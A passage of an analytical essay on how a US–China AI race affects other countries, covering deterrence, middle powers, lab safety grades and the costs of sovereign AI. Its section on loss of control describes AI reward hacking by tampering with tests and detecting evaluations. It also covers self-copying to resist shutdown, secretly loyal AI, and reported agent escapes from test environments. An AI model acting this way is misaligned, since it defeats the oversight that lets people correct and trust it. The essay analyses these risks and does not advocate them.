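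Both arguments are much better at ruling out a sudden victory than a slow one. Fearon also admits having no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Such limits on human foresight are a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold, but they do not make any particular way of defeating it likely.

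A rival might also act before the leader got that far. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably have time to notice if American AI began to pull away, though it might not grasp what that meant. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless research programme, but the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous. Outsiders could therefore suffer terribly from a failed attempt at dominance.

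Nuclear weapons directly protect the nine countries that have them, and more than half of the world's people live elsewhere. Some of them live in countries with a nuclear-armed ally, but they depend on that ally's willingness to risk its own cities for them. Fearon expects AI to help armies take and defend territory in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Nuclear deterrence therefore offers countries like Kenya and Peru little protection against a dominant United States or China.

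### The case for an American winner

Erich Grunewald's top-ranked reply to Tomás B. left aside which values an AGI would absorb. Grunewald was more concerned that censorship and state control of the media in China would make it harder for the world to learn about near-accidents and reckless decisions, as they did with the origins of Covid-19. Grunewald added that the United States has voters, courts, a free press and non-profit groups, which could obstruct anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI and might affect which country would stop a dangerous project sooner.

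Anthropic and members of Congress openly challenged the US government's June 2026 order against the company, which partly supports Grunewald's argument. But foreigners regained access to the public model because Anthropic satisfied the government, not because Congress or a court intervened.

Elections also limit how long outsiders would have to put up with a bad American leader. Afterimage, a non-American commenter, doubted that President Trump cared more about the rest of the world than the Chinese government did. The commenter thought the best argument for the United States was that it would replace its president within four years. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and China removed its presidential term limit in 2018.

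Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues more broadly that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI will make repression possible on an unprecedented scale. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote about steam and electricity, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company asserts such beliefs more confidently than the facts support. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from many of the policies it recommends, though that does not make it wrong about repression.

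Over a very long period, the most important difference might be how well each system can correct its mistakes. A society that cannot criticise its rulers may never discover that they are wrong about something important, such as how to treat animals or minorities. If one country is going to shape the future for centuries, this is a serious reason to prefer a pluralist one. Life under a Communist Party that no one could challenge need not be miserable for most people. The party might police speech less if it had nothing to fear from protest, and a superintelligence could help it avoid blunders like the famine of the Great Leap Forward. However, secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed that much. The worry is about the party's rule and not about Chinese people, since Taiwan shares much of mainland China's culture and is a democracy.

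### Whom do the checks protect?

Most of these American advantages mainly benefit Americans. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a foreigner's property abroad, and a 2008 law let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant for each person. When Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances about mass surveillance, it asked on behalf of Americans. Foreigners whose messages are collected also have no member of Congress to complain to.

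Foreigners do get some indirect protection. American newspapers expose abuses abroad, and American voters sometimes turn against wars, as they did over Vietnam and Iraq. Another commenter, robo, noted that American intellectuals at least argue about whether to put America first, while acquaintances in China seemed puzzled that there could be any other policy. These advantages are real but work slowly. American troops stayed in Vietnam for years after most Americans came to think the war was a mistake.

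The checks might also not survive if the United States won the race. The commenter sanyer argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including Congress and the courts. Another commenter, mako yass, answered that keeping such power from the public would require many skilled researchers to break the law together and keep it secret. Sanyer replied that the researchers might themselves be AI systems, which a chief executive could order to make later systems secretly loyal. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a race to superintelligence would itself undermine liberal democracy, the supposed reason for wanting the United States to win.

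These doubts weaken the case for the United States but don't necessarily reverse it. Suppose a Brazilian rates a world dominated by the United States at 60 out of 100 if the checks on American rulers hold, and a world dominated by China at 20. If American dominance without those checks would also rate 20, the United States is still the better bet unless the checks are certain to fail. If it would rate 0, because unchecked American rulers would meddle more in other countries than Chinese ones, the United States is the better bet only if the checks have more than a one-in-three chance of holding. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how each country would behave abroad if nobody could restrain it.

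### Two records

China's foreign policy looks less dangerous to distant countries than America's does. China's last major war was with Vietnam in 1979. It has one official overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. Since 1979 the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and during the Cold War it helped overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala. Henry Kissinger wrote in *On China* that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, whereas China does not seek converts. In a reply to Tomás B., Ben concluded from this contrast that American values are more attractive, but that people who believe their values are right for everyone are more likely to end up ruling everyone.

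But China has had fewer opportunities to intervene far away. It fought its neighbours because it could not reach anyone else, and they still have reason to worry. Under Mao it also armed communist rebels in Burma and Malaya. In 1895 a European might have thought the United States harmless, since it had a small army and no overseas empire. Three years later it took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam from Spain. The leader swap requires us to imagine China with America's power, and China's behaviour with less power is only a rough guide to what it would do with more.

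If dominance turned out to be more like government than foreign policy, it would also matter how each country has treated people it ruled who could not vote it out. China promised Hong Kong 50 years of autonomy from 1997 but imposed a national security law in 2020 that crushed the opposition. It has also detained enormous numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The United States fought a brutal war to keep the Philippines and has held foreigners without trial at Guantánamo Bay. But it also occupied West Germany and Japan after 1945, helped them become democracies and restored their independence.

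The United States does better on this comparison. But it was generous to Germany and Japan partly because it needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage would not need them.

### Betting on a patron

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that middle powers would be in a bleak position whichever superpower won the race. They are unlikely to catch up and cannot force the leaders to stop. One option is to side with a superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If the chances of these were 60, 80 and 80 per cent, the chance of all three would be 38 per cent. Even if the wager succeeded, the middle power would have no recourse if its patron violated its sovereignty.

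In the interview posted by Reed, Anton Leicht says a patron might want land, a military base or a resource. Denmark, an American ally, has already had some experience of this. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to get Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Denmark could count on its European allies and on opposition within the United States, both of which would matter much less to a president with a decisive advantage.

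A country can depend on a superpower without being humiliated. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States "from a position of strength", as the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. The Emirates have money and energy to offer, but most countries have less to bargain with. If AI made the United States or China self-sufficient, even the Emirates' assets would lose much of their value.

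Forethought therefore suggests that middle powers bargain now, while the leading countries still need their factories and markets. One proposal is to ensure that any superintelligence will refuse to crush them. This would be hard to verify, since tests cannot rule out hidden loyalties even in today's much simpler models. Another is to put American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, which would give the United States a reason to keep its word but would also make its leaders very reluctant to agree.

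If this account is right, outsiders lose more when either country becomes dominant than when one dominant country replaces the other. Someone can reasonably prefer American to Chinese dominance and still think both much worse than a world in which neither country could impose its will.

### Five countries

The difference between American and Chinese dominance depends heavily on where somebody lives.

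| Country | Main exposure to the United States | Main exposure to China | Effect of swapping an American leader for a Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Needs its weapons and perhaps its help in a war | Beijing claims the island | Much worse |
| Poland | Its main protector against Russia | Mostly indirect, through China's ties to Russia | Probably worse |
| Iran | War and sanctions | Main buyer of its oil before the war | Better for the government, unclear for its opponents |
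| Kenya | Aid, trade and military ties | Loans and infrastructure | Small, and could go either way |
| Australia | Close military ally | Largest export market | Probably worse |

The answer is clearest for Taiwan, because the Chinese government wants to rule it, not just sell to it. If China were dominant, Taiwan's people would probably lose their elections and free press, as Hong Kong's did. They have good reason to hope that the United States stays ahead, but less reason to hope that it races towards a decisive advantage, since China might attack before the United States gained one.

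Poles have much more to fear from Russia than from China, so their answer depends more on which dominant power would restrain Russia than on what Americans and Chinese are like. China has kept trading heavily with Russia throughout the war in Ukraine, and a dominant China might have little interest in protecting Poland. But if an American president abandoned NATO, Poles would lose much of their reason to prefer the United States.

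The United States has already used military AI against Iranians. It and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many people could have been reviewing targets at the same time. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

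Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

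The war shows that AI can affect outsiders well before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage. It is weaker evidence that Iranians would be safer if China led in AI. The United States would still have had its aircraft, bombs and bases, and having a model a few months behind the best would probably not have kept it out of the war. The aftermath gives mixed support to Grunewald's point about openness. The public knows about the alleged mistakes because American officials talked to reporters, but nine months later the families in Minab still had no official explanation.

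Iranians also disagree with one another. A supporter of the Islamic Republic might welcome a dominant China that protected it from American attack. A dissident might fear that a dominant China would help the government monitor protesters, since Chinese companies have already sold Iran surveillance equipment, but might well dread American bombs too.

Kenya has no territorial dispute with either country, but both could hurt it without using force, because it owes China money for a railway and has relied on the United States for much of its HIV treatment. Kenya is probably best off when the two compete to lend to it, sell to it and treat its patients. If either became dominant, Kenya would lose the ability to choose between them, and it is hard to say which would then offer better terms.

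Australia has reason to worry about both countries but more about China. After the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. The United States put tariffs on Australian goods in 2025, despite the alliance, but it does not usually punish Australia for asking unwelcome questions. Many Australians also have friends and relatives in the United States and share its language, which may make it easier for them to imagine American dominance as benign, whether or not it would be.

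These answers apply better to an ordinary lead in AI than to a decisive advantage. Poland and Australia are useful to the United States because it has rivals. Without rivals, it would have less reason to protect Poland or to spare Australia from tariffs. Taiwan would probably still prefer the United States, because the Chinese government's claim to the island does not depend on competition with the United States.

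## Does nationality matter if no one can control the most powerful AI?

A choice between American and Chinese dominance assumes that someone in Washington or Beijing would be in charge. If a superintelligence stopped obeying the people who built it, neither government would dominate anybody. Some people conclude that outsiders are asking the wrong question when they ask who will win:

1. A superintelligence may escape its makers' control.
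2. The harm would not stop at the makers' borders.
3. It would therefore make no difference to outsiders which country had built it.
4. A race between countries makes such an escape more likely.

The claim that nationality doesn't matter is the weakest of the four, because one country might be more likely than the other to notice the danger and stop in time.

### How AI could get away from its makers

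Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. First, the reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a model rewarded when software passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Second, the model may behave well in training for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. This is hard to check because the best models can often detect when they are being tested.

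Almost any goal is easier for an AI to reach with more money and computing power, and impossible to reach once someone has shut the AI down. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could therefore resist its makers without any ill will toward them. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it on.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That result is not a forecast of disaster, because an AI that seeks power may fail to get it.

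Small escapes have already happened. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither model was close to superintelligent, so these incidents are weak evidence about whether people could regain control of a superintelligent one, but they make it hard to argue that escapes are only an American or only a Chinese problem.

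National borders would offer little protection from an AI that no one can control. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident reached sheep farms in Wales, where some restrictions lasted until 2012. Software crosses borders more easily than fallout, and a system that could overpower the United States or China could easily overpower a smaller country such as Wales.

### Why a race would make it worse

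Developers can build powerful AI more quickly if they don't worry about safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race therefore takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Officials terrified of losing may also accept risks they would otherwise find outrageous.

Having many competitors is dangerous even if they all mean well. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41 per cent. Their mistakes would probably overlap, since they use similar tests, but the least cautious laboratory would still decide the outcome for everyone.

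Some evidence suggests that competition is already having this effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky (2021) contrasts two views of transformative AI. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who gets it first, and people who hold this view often want their own side to hurry. In the "caution" frame, the priority is that nobody builds it recklessly, so haste and hostility between governments are the danger. Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys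 is more exciting than preventing an accident, and speeding up one's own country's AI is also lucrative.

Which frame fits better depends largely on how hard it is to make AI do what people want. If it is easy, the country that builds a superintelligence will probably control it, so it matters whether that country is the United States or China. If it is extremely hard, whichever country builds one first would probably cause a disaster. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people who work on long-term risks from AI. Some put the chance that problems controlling AI would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, and others above 95.

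Even someone who fears an accident might want one country to hurry now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right, because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work during the most dangerous period. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government wants to use its lead that way, and the Trump administration has shown little interest. It also assumes that China would do nothing in the meantime.

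A national lead may not give any laboratory much time. If the best American models are three to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, the lead would allow at most nine months of extra work. Anthropic could not use even that without risking being overtaken by OpenAI and Google, which are much closer behind it than any Chinese company is. The American companies would have to slow down together to use their lead over China, and the US government would probably have to make them.

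Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is racing to reach superintelligence, though they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

### Would the Communist Party brake sooner?

Once a superintelligence had escaped human control, its nationality would hardly matter. Before then, which country leads matters because it could affect the chance of losing control. For example, if that chance were 20 per cent with the United States in the lead and 10 per cent with China in the lead, anyone who otherwise thought the two equally good should prefer China to lead.

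An unusual argument for expecting that pattern starts from the Chinese Communist Party's determination to keep its power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the party is very afraid someone will use AI to usurp it. He cited a Davos speech in which the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has someone who can shut its AI down, as he says every major Chinese internet company does.

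A superintelligence would threaten the Chinese Communist Party's power more than any dissident could. So the more one believes the party cares mainly about keeping power, the more one might trust it to prevent an AI takeover. American politicians, who have to win elections and raise money from technology companies, may have weaker reasons to stop AI development in time.

Chinese policy gives this some support. In September 2024 an official safety framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle, and guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. China has also accepted slower progress for the sake of other goals.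 Its courts have protected workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and it has refused advanced Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, though probably to help its own chip industry.

But the brakes may be meant for a different kind of emergency. When Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug, Shih gave the example of an AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. An official watching for forbidden content could easily miss a model that produces only party-approved content while copying itself to a server in another country. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, finds that regulators still concentrate on information security and political content, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get much support from them. One major state-affiliated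 think tank accepts that such risks exist but ranks them as a medium-to-low priority, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*.

The brakes also work only if somebody is willing to report a problem. A junior engineer at a Chinese laboratory who finds something alarming would have to tell a superior who may have promised good results to someone more senior. Chernobyl's operators did not know about the flaw that later destroyed their reactor because the Soviet authorities had kept secret a serious accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. Local party officials suppressed the warning even though the party plainly did not want a nationwide epidemic.

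Employees in the United States can more easily go to the press, which fits Erich Grunewald's case for an American winner. Workers at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). It is hard to imagine a similar story about DeepSeek. But few outsiders who learn of a danger this way can make an American company act on it.

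The American government can also hold AI back, as its June order against Fable 5 showed, and Beijing has no known equivalent. But American officials were worried about what people might do with a model already on sale. An AI that escaped by itself might do so earlier, while its developer was still testing it.

Neither government seems eager to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI leaders urged a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". Both governments also have trouble giving power to those with the relevant expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for decisions about testing and releasing models, and that the Chinese agencies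 with authority cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves.

Open weights make an AI even harder to stop, because its developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Chinese leadership might therefore be safer if China stopped releasing the weights of its best models, but outsiders would then lose one of their main protections against being cut off.

### How careful are the laboratories?

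American laboratories are on average more open about safety than Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to early June 2026. One of the categories, "existential safety", covers the companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

| Company | Home | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
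|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The company matters at least as much as the country. Replacing Anthropic with DeepSeek as the leader would look like a step down in safety, while replacing xAI with Z.ai would look like a small step up. A European leader would not necessarily be safer, since Mistral came last despite the EU's strict rules.

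These grades partly measure how much a company publishes. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer explains how it will test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some frameworks provide for deleting a dangerous model and others only for pausing its development. None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework. They mostly defer to the government, an approach the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". That criticism is fair if Chinese regulators mainly check for political content. But a company could also publish a good framework and ignore it when a competitor released a better model.

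Chinese developers have a poor record of publishing safety information. An analysis cited by Thorbecke found that only about 31 of 857 Chinese model releases (3.6 per cent) from 2021 to mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. None of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

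This autumn the Chinese companies began to do more about safety. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to examine whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies may have done less than American ones before partly because their models were behind. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the risks that worry American developers. If that was part of the reason, Chinese companies would probably take more care in the lead than they have so far, but they would also have had less practice.

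Suppose an outsider rates a world led by the United States at 60 out of 100, one led by China at 50 and one in which nobody keeps control at 0. If American leadership carried a 20 per cent chance of losing control, it would score 0.8 × 60 = 48. Chinese leadership would be better only if its risk were below 4 per cent. Shih's remarks and a few official documents do not come close to showing a difference that large. For an outsider who rates the two countries equally, though, even a small difference in safety would decide the matter, and at present the evidence slightly favours the best American laboratories.

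### The same odds, opposite choices

People can agree completely about the dangers and still disagree about whether to race. The following numbers are purely illustrative. If the United States races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the United States wins 80 per cent of the time and China the rest. If the United States slows down, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 per cent, but the American chance of winning otherwise falls to 70 per cent. The value of either policy is

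value = (1 − c) × [w × A + (1 − w) × C]

where c is the chance of catastrophe, w is the chance that the United States wins if there is none, and A and C are the values that a person puts on an American and a Chinese win.

| Person | American win | Chinese win | Value of racing | Value of slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 60 | 50 | 46.4 | 48.45 | Slow |
| American | 90 | 40 | 64 | 63.75 | Race |

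The outsider mildly prefers an American victory but has little to gain from making it more likely, so a five-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth more to them. The American has much more to lose if China wins, so the two disagree even though neither has misunderstood anything.

A small change in the risk would reverse the American's choice. If slowing down cut the risk to 14 per cent instead of 15, it would be worth 64.5 to the American and would be the better policy. The outsider would prefer slowing unless it left the risk above about 18.6 per cent. In return for the lower risk, the outsider would accept a fall in the American chance of winning from 80 per cent to 46 per cent, while the American would not accept a fall below 71 per cent.

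Slowing down may also reduce the American chance of winning by less than these numbers assume. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the American safety rules under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and a stricter second round perhaps another 1 per cent. Together, they would shrink a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If slowing lowered the American chance of winning only to 78 per cent, it would be worth 67.15 to the American, well above the value of racing. But rules that add so little cost might not cut the risk of catastrophe by five points. A long pause might, but it would give China more time to catch up unless China paused too.

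Outsiders do not all have the same values, either. Someone in Taiwan might rate an American win at 80 and a Chinese win at 5. Racing would then be worth 52 and slowing about 48.9, so this person would want the United States to race, and by a wider margin than the American does. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies a rating below 0 for the rival's victory. Someone who believed that could rationally accept a very large risk of extinction to prevent the rival from winning, though few of the 1.4 billion people living under the Communist Party today would say they would be better off dead.

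Safer methods would help all three without changing who wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, and that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research cut the risk of catastrophe in a race from 20 to 15 per cent, racing would be worth 49.3 to the outsider, more than slowing down is worth in the original example. Unlike a nuclear lock, however, a method that makes AI more obedient also makes the technology more useful, which could tempt both countries to go faster.

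## What national control of AI would give a country, and what it costs

A government outside the United States and China has no say in whether those two race each other, but it can choose how much control it wants over the AI its own people use. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats this control as a matter of degree. The options range from rules about data to chip factories, and a country can skip steps. As a country moves toward building its own chip factories, the costs rise much faster than the protection.

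Most of the costs in the table are rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski. The figure for frontier models comes from *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay by Anton Leicht, and covers training and four years of research.

| Rung | What it prevents | What it leaves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling data and rules | Foreigners reading sensitive records; ministries buying models nobody has tested | Cut-offs | Mostly legal work, plus tens of millions of dollars a year for testers and training |
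| Running models on one's own computers | Sudden loss of a service | Ageing models, with their makers' slant | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions |
| Adapting open models | Neglect of local languages and needs | Reliance on whoever trained the original | Under $10 million a model |
| Owning data centres | Losing out when computing power is scarce | Reliance on American chips | $3–5 billion for 100,000 processors |
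| Training frontier models | Refusal of the best models; some loss of profits abroad | Reliance on American chips | About $500 billion |
| Making chips | A chip embargo | Reliance on foreign machines and designs | Tens of billions for one advanced factory |

Governments can easily mistake storing data inside the country for controlling it. A law that keeps patient records on computers inside the country doesn't stop a foreign company from managing those computers, or a foreign court from asking that company for the records. Singh and Sengupta call local storage *data localisation*, and use *data sovereignty* only when the country also controls the machines and software.

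Running models at home is probably the best value on the ladder, because after a cut-off the country keeps a model that slowly goes out of date instead of losing it overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough processors to run them, since a hosting company can close its service as easily as a developer can. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. Large clusters cost $30,000 to $50,000 per processor, so 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million at that rate. They might handle a ministry's most sensitive work, but nowhere near a whole country's.

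Adapting an open model costs little and can help people whom the big developers neglect. India supports Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and already help in health care and education. But a country that only adapts models needs a new one from abroad whenever the old one falls too far behind.

Data centres raise the cost from millions to billions, and much of the dependence on other countries remains. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its chips are still American, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on working with China. Britain has committed £2 billion to public computing, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a frontier training cluster.

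Even a country with its own chip factory depends on foreign technology. Rapidus, a Japanese company, expects to need about ¥5 trillion (more than $30 billion) to mass-produce advanced chips, and it relies on IBM's technology and ASML's machines. No degree of national control protects a country from what others do with AI. If Brazil trained a frontier model, an American or Chinese system that escaped control could still harm Brazilians, and adding another lab to the race might make such an escape more likely.

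Singh and Sengupta offer a simple model of how to divide the money. Spending *x* on one kind of control gives a country

capacity = 1 − e^(−ax)

where 1 is full control and *a* measures how well the country turns money into results. If the first $100 million brings capacity to 63 per cent, the second adds 23 points and the third fewer than 9. A government should therefore spend something on each kind of control and stop where the last dollar does equal good everywhere. This seems right for data rules and language models. It fits frontier training badly, because the first few billion dollars may buy only a model that is already out of date.

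### The price of keeping up

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, one run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth at those rates would raise the cost to between $14 billion and $43 billion by 2030. That range could well be too high, because growth may be slowing as power and capital run short.

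The cost of matching a given level of AI ability falls quickly, because better methods halve the computing required about every eight months. At that rate, a country could match a model that costs $1 billion to train in 2027 for about $44 million in 2030, and for less with better chips. A determined country with capable engineers can therefore build a model as capable as the best from a few years earlier. That would be good enough for sorting tax returns, but much less dependable for stopping cyberattacks.

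The final training run is a small part of the cost of reaching the frontier. Leicht estimates that a project to get there would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and five to six gigawatts of power, and would cost $275 billion to $300 billion. He says these figures could be far off, but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. Much of the computing power would go to experiments and to AI agents that do the lab's own programming. People who think catching up is cheap often cite the few million dollars that a Chinese developer spent on one final run, but that figure excludes nearly all the other costs.

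### Would exclusion ruin Europe?

On 11 June 2026, the day before Washington cut off Fable 5, eight authors published *Europe 2031*, a story about what could happen if Europe carries on as it is. In its *Summary* (2026), France and Germany propose requiring critical public services to use European AI. When a wave of ransomware arrives in 2027, the organisations that switched early are the ones that pay, because their defences are well behind the frontier. In 2029 Washington rations the best models by country. By 2031 it is trying to seize ASML, and Europe's options are to become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone.

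*Europe 2031* assumes that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution but arrive within years, that the best models will be far more useful than the rest, that Washington will ration them and that Europe cannot build its own. Daan Juijn and his co-authors want Europe to host huge data centres built by American companies in return for guaranteed access to those companies' models, and to concentrate on robotics and other things that the leaders need. They are not asking for a European rival to ChatGPT. Juijn says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) that Europe should assume "we have lost that competition".

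Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* describes the Europe 2031 proposal for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2031, which is expected to mean 55 gigawatts. Europe has about 2 gigawatts now, so this would be an enormous undertaking. Running continuously, that much computing would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024.

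The scenario is least convincing on how much damage exclusion would do. Even if AI added ten percentage points a year to growth, a steady one-year lag would leave Europe's output about 9.5 per cent lower. That is a severe loss, but the lag would have to keep growing to ruin the continent. The scenario makes it grow partly by assuming that both Washington and Beijing ban open frontier models, although free models are one of China's best ways to win customers abroad. This arithmetic may understate the damage, however, because it leaves out competition. A carmaker with worse AI could lose its customers to one with better AI.

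Jo Caudron, an author and speaker on technology, replies in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should stop chasing the most powerful models and compete on how well it uses AI. Caudron argues that others designed this race and Europe can't win it. A more capable model is often no more useful, just as a Ferrari would do nothing for public transport in Paris. Building on American chips and models would also deepen Europe's dependence, because American law applies to American companies wherever their data centres are.

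The point about usefulness has some support. Silicon Continent argues that a lack of intelligence rarely holds organisations back. They need to redesign their work and overcome internal resistance, and replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one does little to help with either. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thinks a lead in frontier AI is probably temporary.

Caudron allows that the most powerful models are occasionally useful. In cybersecurity, however, the need for them is constant, and attackers can choose them too. Caudron's plan also depends on others continuing to develop leading models and publish the results. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". In June, Washington's letter took two of the best models away from users everywhere, and the world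 order survived. Caudron's further claim that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the whole world order therefore looks doubtful.

### The factory and the model

Some people who accept that Europe won't build the best models propose that America supply the models, Europe supply the factories and industrial data, and the two share the profits. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that Europe would lose badly. To be useful in a factory, a model would have to take in the company's methods, trade secrets, prices and correspondence. The company could not then easily switch suppliers, while the American supplier could still walk away and so would get most of the profit. Caffarra doubts that any contract would prevent this for long, and points to the European firms that built businesses on American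 search engines and app stores in the hope of fair treatment.

Suppose a German toolmaker and an American laboratory can earn €100 million a year together. Without the deal, the laboratory would earn nothing and the toolmaker could earn €60 million using another model. They split the extra €40 million equally, so the toolmaker gets €80 million. A few years later, the toolmaker has rebuilt its factory around the American model and would earn only €10 million if it left. If they renegotiate and again split the extra equally, the toolmaker gets €55 million, less than the €60 million it could have earned by choosing the other model at the start.

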